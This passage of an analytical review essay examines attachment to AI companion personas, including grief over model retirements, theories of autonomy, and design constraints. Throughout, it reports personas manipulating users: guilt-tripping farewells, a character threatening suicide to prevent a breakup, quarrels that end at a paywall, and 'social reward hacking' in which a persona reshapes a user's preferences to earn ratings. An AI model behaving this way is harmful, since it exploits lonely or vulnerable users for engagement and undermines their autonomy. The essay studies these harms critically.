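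The idea also suggests another way for AI to displace friends. On De Freitas's account, Daniel might stop ringing people because he is using up his care on Maya, whereas the usual worry is that Maya will satisfy his need for company. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to look after.

So far the experiments don't support the idea that guilt keeps users from leaving. The hurt plea was the least effective of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. Some users of the exercise coach Laura preferred her to a human trainer because they felt less guilty about letting her down. However, Jessie's users had known her for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas's account is about attached users.

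He predicts that increasing people's attachment will make the hurt plea more effective, and that feeling responsible for an AI helps explain why some users see less of other people, even after allowing for the comfort they get from it. Neither prediction has been tested. Researchers could test the first fairly easily by giving people a warm or cold persona for a month and then randomly assigning how it responds to their last goodbye. Kirk and colleagues' trial included a month of use and a final goodbye, but didn't vary the persona's response.

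### Sixteen people in love

Users in long relationships with AI describe pressure of this kind. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared chat extracts in a diary exercise.

One man told his AI companion that he was tired of studying. She replied that this made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life got better, and he dropped the subject to ask what was worrying her. A woman had to swear to her companion every morning that she loved him, and he never believed her. Another said that her AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and that winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. When a Character.AI user wanted to break up with a character, the character threatened to kill himself, which frightened her even though she knew he wasn't real.

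Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. These patterns are older than chatbots. Some shopping sites, for example, make customers click on something like "No, I like paying full price" to turn down an offer. The definition can be hard to apply because the same sentence may serve both the user and the product. The companions in the study ended nearly every message with a question, which keeps people on the app and is also what a good listener does.

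A study of 16 people can show that something happens, and the chat extracts are stronger evidence than hearsay, but the study can't show how often it happens. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of users, one suicide threat among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 30%. But the researchers recruited on social media and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which extracts to share.

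The study can't show that these patterns kept anyone in a relationship. Six of the 16 people had ended theirs. One of them had nearly kept the app because of her companion's emotional farewell, but the companion had earlier encouraged her to go out and talk to people.

### When the company ends it

Sometimes the company ends the relationship. Media researchers call the loss of a television character or presenter a parasocial breakup. In 2003, Jonathan Cohen published a scale for measuring reactions to such a loss, and Lather and Moyer-Guse later studied viewers whose favourite characters had gone off the air during a writers' strike. Viewers with stronger bonds tend to be more upset. But a company can change an AI persona while keeping its name, whereas the old episodes of a cancelled series stay the same.

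In February 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic role-play from the chatbot after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after this change and OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

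These figures describe posts rather than people, and angry users post more than contented ones. Some Replika customers were also complaining about losing a feature they had paid for. To separate grief from annoyance, the same team asked active Replika users to imagine losing their companion or something else they liked. De Freitas reports that users expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, including a favourite game character, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was a pet. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison with a parasocial breakup, although people are often poor at predicting their own grief.

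After the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users held digital funerals and others tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, according to research by Banks summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

The loss of an AI companion may be harder to get over when it's unclear whether the loss is permanent. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about such endings. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion. One user couldn't stop feeding old conversations into new systems, despite knowing that "she will glitch, and die again".

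People who had chosen to leave seemed to find more closure than those who had not. One user, whose companion had helped them realise that they were transgender, ended the relationship because they didn't want to keep hiding in "a digital space". This difference is uncertain because few of the posts described chosen endings, and people who choose to leave have probably done some of their grieving already. The researchers' summary table also contradicts their text by listing repeated repair attempts as the typical response to chosen endings.

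### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5, then restored it within days after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of Lai's categories. Grief was a prominent part of the protest, but the posts don't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt it.

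Lai also found that removing choice helped turn private complaints into demands for rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." This finding describes the protest well but is weak evidence of a cause, because people who complain about losing a choice are likely to talk about their right to choose.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users defended the model because of what they had built up with it over time, but also because they found its replacements inadequate and OpenAI's decisions unreasonable, so using the hashtag could reflect attachment or a preference for a better tool.

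OpenAI had reasons for changing the model's manner. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later presented less "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. Sycophantic replies make people feel understood but give them worse advice, so the change may have been good for most users and painful for those who had grown attached to the old manner.

### Moving a companion to another app

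In principle, a user could take a persona's description and chat history to another service. Many people in China tried this in the summer of 2026, when the chatbots Yuanbao, Doubao and Qianwen retired the characters that users had made. New national rules on human-like AI took effect at about the same time, but the timing doesn't prove the rules forced the removals, and several companion apps kept operating with new restrictions.

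Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users felt that their companion had come back. Others found that it used the same loving words without the warmth, or referred to events that had never happened. One described the move as losing a lover for a second time. (The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect users' privacy.)

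Moving a persona to another model is likely to give mixed results, because the persona will joke, comfort and hesitate differently even if the new model is given the same description and history.

These moves also approximate a test of attachment that the research lacks, in which an app would swap a user's persona for an equally good one with the same memories. Some people kept missing the original, which suggests that they were attached to that particular persona and not just to having company. But the new versions often remembered less or had fewer features, so these users may just have missed a better product.

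### A friend that a company owns

The company behind an AI persona can change or withdraw it, and can do this to every user's companion at once. Friends also change, move away and die, but no third party owns the friendship. When a friend changes, a person can usually ask why. Daniel could ask his AI companion, Maya, but it might have no information about what the company did, and it would answer in the character the company had just given it.

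Wu and Lai both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Leaving a persona means losing the thing the user wants to keep. Complaining worked for GPT-4o's users in August 2025, but it took a public campaign and the result lasted only six months. These limits on exit and voice give a company leverage over its users even if it never changes anything.

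Users can reduce their dependence on the company behind a persona, but few can end it. Running a model on one's own computer keeps it out of a company's control, but takes equipment and skill. One RedNote user who received this advice replied that they didn't own a computer. Renting a model from a supplier and building a companion around it is easier, but the supplier can withdraw the model.

Companies even have some control over what users can save. Doubao announced that people could view and save their histories until 15 October, three months after it retired the characters, whereas Qianwen announced that access would end on the day of the shutdown.

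### Designed, learned or imitated

Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed" to hold on to their users, but their transcripts show only what the personas said, not why they said it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open the question of why, which has at least three possible answers.

- **Design.** Someone at the company may have written an instruction such as "if the user says goodbye, give them a reason to stay".
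- **Learning from engagement.** The company may have trained the model on how long people stayed, or tested several versions and kept the one with the longest sessions. The persona could then become clingy without anyone at the company having read a single farewell.
- **Imitation.** Novels, films and online role-play are full of lovers who beg each other not to go. A model asked to play a devoted girlfriend may continue the scene in the usual way.

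The more theatrical replies plausibly imitate role-play and fiction. The character who grabs the user's arm does so between asterisks, as people write actions in online role-play. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, modelling him on a mentally ill character from a book. Imitation is a less obvious explanation for quarrels that end at a paywall, but a jealous character and a daily message limit could produce those quarrels even if nobody planned to combine the two.

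The audit doesn't establish why the apps differ. Flourish shows that an app can do without these tactics, but it differs from the others in its purpose, its instructions and perhaps its model. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, so some of the difference between apps may come from who wrote the characters.

A company could find out why its persona clings to departing users by sending the same goodbyes to successive versions of its product. It would start with the original model and a plain description of the character, then use the model after the company's own training, and finally add the company's instructions. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of replies were clingy at the first two steps and 60% at the third. The model's imitation of the character would then explain half of the clinginess, and the instructions would explain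 the rest. A jump at the second step would suggest that training was responsible, and the training records would show whether the company had rewarded the model for the time users spent with it.

Outsiders can do the first step with models whose weights are public, but they need the company's records for the rest. Those records might show that more than one explanation is true. A model could have picked up pleading farewells from fiction, and a company could have kept them because a test showed that people stayed longer.

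## When influence from a persona reduces autonomy

Suppose a user stays on an app because its persona begged them to, and is later glad they did. Whether staying was the user's own choice depends on what makes a choice one's own, which philosophers disagree about.

People can lack autonomy in one matter and have it elsewhere in their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who generally govern themselves but may be unable to control their smoking. Similarly, someone attached to a persona might run a business well and still be unable to judge one piece of the persona's advice.

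### Standing by a choice

In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that people govern themselves when they endorse the desires they act on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains this as a hierarchy of desires. A woman may have a first-order desire to talk to her AI companion tonight. If she also wants that desire to move her, which is a second-order desire, the conversation is her own choice. If she wishes the desire would go away but opens the app anyway, she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

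On this account, a choice that other people find odd can still be autonomous, as long as the person endorses the desire behind it. But a hypnotist could implant both the desire and the endorsement, and the victim would still count as autonomous. A persona might do something similar more slowly. If Maya often tells Daniel that there's nothing wrong with needing her, she may shape both his wish to talk to her and his opinion of that wish.

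Dworkin added a second condition, procedural independence, to rule such cases out. It requires that influence not make a person's endorsement "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Vice argues that some people meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. John Christman instead judges whether a desire is autonomous by its history, so brainwashing counts against its autonomy. This test can produce awkward results when someone endorses a desire but not how it came about. For example, Daniel could be glad that he is fond of Maya but furious to learn that a company had tested six versions of her on him.

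### Influence the user can't see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion by how each influences people's decisions. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives that they can weigh. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they know what is happening. Manipulation is hidden influence on how people decide, and it usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as guilt or loneliness. It is more worrying when it targets one person's weaknesses more closely.

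Two of Susser and colleagues' examples concern someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in. They tempted her, but she knew what they were doing and could take it into account. In the other, she plans to spend the evening drinking, though she agrees she shouldn't. Her friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think these friends manipulated her, even though she made the better choice.

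On this account, a persona can reduce a user's autonomy even if she is content, and even if she would have chosen the same thing anyway. People care about making up their own minds as well as about the result. Susser and colleagues cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. They accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to stop a kidnapping, but it still does some harm.

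An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. They would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there so that smokers would drink instead. Similarly, a user may reasonably assume that a persona is friendly because friendly products are pleasant to use. If the company had adjusted the friendliness to sell supplements, the influence would be hidden even though the user could see the friendliness.

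This account fits some persona behaviour poorly. Susser and colleagues don't count blatant guilt trips as manipulation, so a persona that openly pleads with a user not to go may only be applying pressure. They also require that someone intended the influence to be hidden, so a model that learned to discourage users from leaving without anyone planning it wouldn't count as manipulative. On a rival view, manipulation is careless influence, where the influencer wants an effect and doesn't care whether people get good reasons. This seems to fit AI better, because a company that trains a persona to lengthen sessions and never checks how it keeps people talking is careless whatever it intended.

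### Depending on others

Neither account requires people to decide alone. On relational accounts, other people even help make autonomy possible by teaching us to deliberate and giving us options. Susser and colleagues take this view, and borrow Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author" of their life. The psychologist Carol Gilligan had earlier criticised theories that measured growing up by separation from others.

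A relationship can support autonomy by building self-trust. The philosopher Paul Benson argues that autonomous people need enough confidence in their own judgment to take responsibility for their decisions. A persona that asks a shy man what he wants from his job, and helps him practise telling his manager, might give him some of that confidence. He would be better able to run his life even though he depended on the persona.

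Relational accounts can also be stricter than Frankfurt's. Some philosophers hold that people who live under another's command aren't autonomous even if they freely chose to. Dworkin disagreed and accepted that someone could autonomously choose a life of obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the risk that, on the stricter view, "autonomous" could come to mean living in a way the theorist approves of.

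### The case for leaving attached adults alone

An adult who installs a companion app knows that it is software, and many deeply attached users say their companion isn't sentient. They may have good reasons for wanting one, such as company at night or a chance to say something difficult for the first time. Some have gained a clearer idea of who they are. Overriding their choice for their own good is paternalism, which respect for autonomy is supposed to protect people from.

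The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any plausible idea of basic autonomy must cover most adults, because responsibility and equal political standing depend on it. If strong attachment were enough to invalidate consent, it would also invalidate much of the consent people give within marriage. It is also somewhat insulting to tell a lonely person that her happiest relationship doesn't count as her own choice, particularly if nobody is offering her a better one.

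This is a strong argument against stopping adults from having AI companions, but a much weaker one against regulating the companies. If a company has to disclose that a sponsor paid for a recommendation, the user loses nothing she chose. The argument also depends heavily on users choosing "knowingly". Users know that the persona is artificial, but they rarely know its instructions or what the company rewarded during training. The argument doesn't apply to children, whose autonomy is still developing.

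### Preferences that the relationship produced

The best argument that a persona's influence reduces autonomy is that the bond helps create the preferences that people later cite as consent. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) develops this as a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers usually specify a goal and then use people's feedback to check whether the system meets it. This works best if what people want and how they judge the results stay fixed while they use the system, but a long relationship can change both.

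Suppose a company trains an AI persona, Maya, on users' nightly satisfaction ratings. In January, a user named Daniel wants to sleep better and make peace with his brother. Maya can't easily help with either, but she can easily reassure him. If she does this enough, he may come to want reassurance most and, by March, give her top marks every night. His ratings would be honest, but Maya would have earned them partly by changing what he asks for.

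Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI system uses relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, earning longer chats or better ratings while harming the user's long-term well-being. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it can clean up more mess. Social reward hacking can happen even if neither the company nor the user intends it.

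They propose socioaffective alignment as the remedy, meaning that developers should judge a system partly by how it and its user change each other over time. This raises three conflicts within a single person:

- Should the AI give the user what they want now, or challenge them for the sake of what they want in the long run?
- How can people's choices remain their own when the relationship keeps reshaping their preferences?
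- How should people balance a good AI companion against their need for other people?

Spouses and friends reshape each other's preferences too. A man who learned to love opera from his wife loves it no less authentically. But his wife also changes and lives with the results, whereas the company behind a persona earns money when users stay. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something "that never criticises you", a view a company can sincerely hold and still profit from.

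The argument shows that satisfaction ratings can't prove a bond is harmless, but not that any particular bond is harmful. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. In their later trial, a month with a warm AI increased people's wish for AI companionship. This fits the argument, but people can also learn from experience that they like something. A user's approval after six months is still evidence, though it would be stronger if she also approved of how she came to feel that way.

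### Ruth, Owen and Farah

Three invented users show how the accounts differ. Ruth is a widow who chose a companion app for the evenings. The app tells her how it sets the persona's manner and what it remembers, says goodbye when she does, and lets her take her chat history elsewhere. Owen has used the same general-purpose assistant at work for two years and trusts it. When he asks about mattresses, it steers him to one whose maker has secretly paid for the recommendation. Farah has a long-term illness and takes every health decision to one persona, from whether to skip a tablet to whether to see a doctor. Its advice is unsponsored and usually sensible.

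| | Ruth | Owen | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they notice the influence? | Yes, for the most part | No, the payment is secret | Yes, though perhaps not any slant in the advice |
| Does it appeal to reasons? | Partly, and partly to affection she asked for | It seems to, but the reasons are selective | Yes, but she has stopped checking them |
| Would they endorse it on reflection? | Probably | Perhaps the mattress, but probably not the method | Yes, although the persona helped to form her opinion |
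| Can they leave at reasonable cost? | Yes | Yes | Only with difficulty, since nobody else knows her history |

Ruth's autonomy looks intact on every account. A relational theorist would want to know whether she still sees her friends. If she stopped seeing them, that would be a reason to worry about her life, but it wouldn't by itself show that the choice wasn't hers.

If Owen learns about the payment, doesn't mind and keeps the mattress, there is little wrong with the hidden influence by a simple endorsement test. In the bookshop experiment, most people who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it. Susser and colleagues would say that the company wronged Owen either way. Their view seems better here, because he took the advice as help from an assistant that had earned his trust, and the company used that trust to sell him something. He is free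 to shop elsewhere, but that doesn't help him if he has no reason to look.

Farah's case is harder to judge. There is no hidden influence to object to, and she endorses the arrangement wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt would probably consider her autonomous. Stricter philosophers would say she has handed over too much of her life. But people with chronic illnesses also defer to a good doctor for years, and hardly anyone thinks they lose their autonomy by doing so.

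A patient who relies on a doctor can ask for a second opinion, and the doctor answers to a regulator. Farah's reliance on the persona is more worrying if she can no longer tell whether advice is good, or has nobody else to ask, because her reliance has left her less able to judge what she relies on. If the persona has taught her what her blood tests mean and she argues with her consultant more confidently than before, the same reliance has probably made her more autonomous. Counting the decisions she brings to the persona can't show which of these has happened.

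### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, looked for lost autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

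Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. Claude models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's belief in a government plot, for example, counts as severe potential for distorting their view of reality.

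Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe potential for distorting value judgments or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than in those about software (under 1%).

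Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, sometimes with serious consequences such as ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way they seemed to recognise as not their own. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates probably miss some cases, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. Most users with distorted beliefs still held them, so a search for regret would have missed these users.

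Sharma and colleagues identify four "amplifying factors", none of which they count as disempowerment: attachment, treating the AI as an authority, relying on it to function, and being vulnerable. But among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when attachment was stronger. Of the four factors, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest associations. Most of the attachment was to Claude itself, not to a character the user had invented.

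This suggests, but can't show, that attachment caused the harm. People who treat Claude as a partner probably talk more about relationships, where the risk is higher anyway. The same model rated both attachment and disempowerment from the same transcript, so a remark like "you understand me better than anyone" could have raised both ratings.

The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels. A model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study covers one company's product and analyses each conversation separately, so it can't follow a user like Farah over a year. Repeatedly asking "what should I do?" also counts towards a moderate rating for action distortion, although it can be a sensible way to use a good adviser.

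User approval wouldn't have exposed the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to reduce autonomy got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations that showed signs of users acting in ways they regretted got a thumbs-up less often than average. Kirk and colleagues would predict this pattern, since people can object to an influence only once they recognise it. The ratings don't test that explanation cleanly, because users choose what to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

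### What trials measure instead

Randomised trials are better at identifying causes, but they haven't measured autonomy. Kirk and colleagues measured enjoyment, attachment and health in their trial of warm and cold AI. Comfort with self-disclosure, one of the attachment measures, averaged 68 out of 100, and the warm versions raised it by about 2.5 points over the cold ones. This comfort could reflect a considered decision to confide or a failure to think about where the information goes. Luettgau and colleagues recorded whether people followed advice and how they felt afterwards. But people can follow advice autonomously, and they can also ignore good advice because a persona has turned them against it.

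A trial could test endorsement more directly. After a month with a warm or cold persona, participants would learn how the researchers had set its manner and what they had instructed it to recommend. They would then say which of their decisions they wanted to take back, and explain their reasons for keeping the rest without the persona's help. If people with the warm persona took back more decisions than people with the cold one, its warmth had probably influenced them in ways they didn't endorse. If they didn't take back more, the influence might be compatible with autonomy on Frankfurt's account, but Susser and colleagues would still object that it was hidden from participants for a month.

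## Design constraints and the evidence for them

Companies can improve a persona without settling what autonomy is. For example, if a persona never claims to have a sister, its users have one less false claim to rely on, and hardly any philosopher of autonomy would object. Most proposed constraints on AI personas are similarly easy to agree with, but researchers have tested only a few of them on people, so it is harder to say whether they work.

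### Turning down the warmth

The most direct constraint is to make a persona seek a relationship less. This mainly addresses the second of the four questions about autonomy, whether influence appeals to reasons, because a persona that doesn't act invested in its user has less affection to use in place of reasons. It is also the best-tested constraint. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were less attached after a month with a colder persona than after a month with a warmer one, and they found the colder persona about as helpful.

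Turning the warmth down slightly may not help, though, because attachment in the trial peaked at moderate warmth. A company that removed only the most gushing lines from a very warm persona could end up with one that people bond with more. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes the company's aim as a middle ground, in which ChatGPT is warm and thoughtful by default but doesn't seek to form emotional bonds. That may be close to the manner that people in the trial bonded with most easily.

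Making personas less warm would disadvantage users who want the warmth. Ruth, the widow who chose a companion for the evenings, would get a duller one. A company could let her pick the persona's manner, but when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice of styles, more than half picked the sycophantic one.

The OpenAI essay also proposes limits on what an assistant may say about itself. It argues that users could become confused or unhealthily dependent if ChatGPT had an invented past, love interests, a fear of dying or a wish to preserve itself. A rule against such claims mainly helps users notice what is influencing them, but nobody seems to have tested the rule on its own. The warm personas in Kirk and colleagues' trial claimed feelings and experiences, but they also joked and showed interest in the user, so the trial can't show how much the claims contributed. Hwang and colleagues'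 survey suggests that such claims may matter less than one would expect, since a persona's perceived capacity to feel did not consistently predict users' bond with it.

The rule would be worth having even if it left attachment unchanged. Daniel shouldn't have to weigh an invented sister's estrangement when deciding what to do about his real brother. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month of conversations also shifted participants' beliefs about consciousness in AI generally, so what one persona says about itself may affect how people see other personas.

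Some users want the pretence, however. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who told Replika that his wife had cheated on him. It responded with a question about his name, and he angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once. An app could reasonably let characters have a past inside a story the user has asked for, as long as they drop it when someone sincerely asks.

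### The dispute over reminders

Other constraints inform users about the persona without changing it. New York and California, for example, now require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains the reasoning behind such rules, which is that people should be less likely to become close to a chatbot, or dependent on it, if they remember that it can't feel human emotion.

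*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a version of Zhang and colleagues' first survey of Character.AI users, also argues that children and people with mental health problems may be especially likely to bond with a chatbot and confide in it. Systems that encourage this should therefore make clear that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. A reminder might also help someone who knows this at the start of an evening but loses sight of it later. There is some experimental support for disclosure, since students in Kleinert and colleagues' study felt less close to a partner they knew was an AI. But they learned this only once, before they started, and had no existing bond that it could weaken.

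Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They point out that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is, and that several studies have found that they become attached anyway.

They also think that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could strengthen the bond. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and so won't judge them, tease them or turn others against them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so the reminders might increase attachment by encouraging people to confide more.

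Their most serious concern is that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could distress them. Some users are sad about this even as they take comfort from the chatbot. If someone feels supported only by the chatbot, a reminder could leave them feeling even more alone. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo warns, a user might come to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in a final message.

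The argument that users already know what reminders tell them is strong, and it fits the interviews in which deeply attached users denied that their chatbot was sentient. The claim that reminders could deepen the bond is weaker, because a reminder gives experienced users no new reason to confide, and the students in Kleinert and colleagues' study wrote slightly less when they knew their partner was an AI.

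The argument about distress is plausible. Nguyen and colleagues quote a woman who told her chatbot that she felt sad to be venting to an AI, because it seemed to mean she had nobody else. Her remark shows that this sadness exists, but not that reminders make it more common. One final message also can't show that a reminder would have made things worse, but it is a good reason to test reminders before sending them to people in crisis.

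No published trial appears to have done so, so both sides rely on indirect evidence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and want research on when to send or pause them. Michigan State University (2026) adds that researchers need to find the best wording.

A trial could randomly assign users of a companion app to receive one notice at sign-up, notices at fixed intervals, or notices that stop when the user seems distressed, and then track their attachment and loneliness for a few months. Until someone runs such a trial, a clear statement at the start and a truthful answer whenever the user asks seem better than a pop-up that interrupts a distressed user.

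### Why a label may not make people independent

Reminding Daniel that Maya is an AI and labeling the tablets she recommends "Sponsored" both help him notice the influence, but they may do little for the other three questions.

One reason is that a general label doesn't tell people how the chatbot is influencing them. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, more than half of the shoppers who saw a label and a warning still chose a sponsored book. The label told them that the chatbot was promoting a book, but not that it had made the others sound dull. To correct for that, they would have had to read about the other books elsewhere.

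Knowing about a reaction also doesn't stop it. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog discusses whether a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is enough to protect people from the pitfalls of humanising it. According to the post, even another possible intervention, inspired by work on misinformation, may fail to override such a deep tendency. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that telling readers an AI had written advice about conflicts lowered their trust but didn't significantly reduce the advice's effect on them.

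A label doesn't give the user an alternative either. A patient who learns that her surgeon gets a fee for every implant is better informed, but she can't do much about it unless she can see another surgeon. Daniel may know what Maya is and still have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning. The company should tell him, but telling him doesn't entitle it to use his trust however it likes.

### Goodbyes, breaks and time limits

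Constraints on how conversations end address the fourth question, whether the user can leave without undue difficulty. The simplest is a clean exit, in which Daniel says goodnight and Maya says goodnight back. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments in effect tested this, since their comparison group got a neutral farewell and left sooner than people who got a manipulative one. A clean exit has no obvious downside for users, though the company loses some minutes of use.

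It is harder to ensure that users can leave for good without being pressured to stay or return. Chen and Hiniker describe a precedent in dating apps, some of which sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. Match Group, one of the companies involved, is now under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A similar rule for AI personas would also have to cover what the persona says, since a companion could still plead with a user who is trying to cancel.

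OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions that ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions. Unlike a time limit, a reminder lets the user decide whether to stop. There seem to be no published tests of how reminders or time limits affect attachment to an AI persona. A short daily limit may not prevent a bond, since Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for only five to ten minutes each weekday and their separation distress still rose.

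A time limit might protect a user's sleep even if it had no effect on attachment. It could also cut someone off during a crisis or become a sales tool. Caps on free messages already work somewhat like time limits, and one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had to pay to get past one to make up with her AI boyfriend.

### Sending people elsewhere

A persona can also encourage its user to talk to other people or get a second opinion. This gives the user more reasons to compare and makes leaving the persona easier, because someone else will know the user's situation. Farah, who takes every health decision to one persona, would probably gain more from this than from any label.

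There is good evidence that talking to other people eases loneliness. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

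But the researchers supplied the fellow student. A chatbot that tells a lonely user to reach out to someone leaves the hardest part to the user, and the study didn't test whether such a suggestion works. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts had mixed results with her chatbot's suggestions. She followed its advice to talk to others about her problems and said that it had helped her improve as a person. When the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

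A trial of such suggestions could take its main measure from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants in a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, apparently the one by MIT and OpenAI, said before and after whether they would turn to an AI or a human to talk about personal issues. According to the paper's full title, AI emotional support shifts preferences even when people haven't chosen it, presumably towards AI. A persona that occasionally mentions the user's friends would have to offset this shift.

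Emotional dependence can begin in products that aren't sold as companions. When participants could talk to ChatGPT about anything, 9.6% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) points out that rules for companion apps don't cover this incidental use, and recommends excluding emotional support conversations from the engagement figures that companies try to raise. That seems sensible, because a company that counts long emotional conversations as a success has little reason to suggest that users call a friend.

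### Memory, sales and updates

With user control of memory, Daniel can see, correct, delete or export what Maya has stored about him. This helps him notice how the persona tailors its replies and makes it easier for him to leave. It probably won't weaken his attachment much. Kirk and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers each gave some people a model with memory and others one without, and the bond was about as strong either way. Neither trial let users control the memory.

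How an app displays its memory may matter more than what it stores. Rauh and colleagues point out that Replika's diary and memory features add to the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. A plain list would let users check the stored facts just as well. Forgetting has drawbacks too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who repeatedly reminded a character of their shared history, which it kept forgetting.

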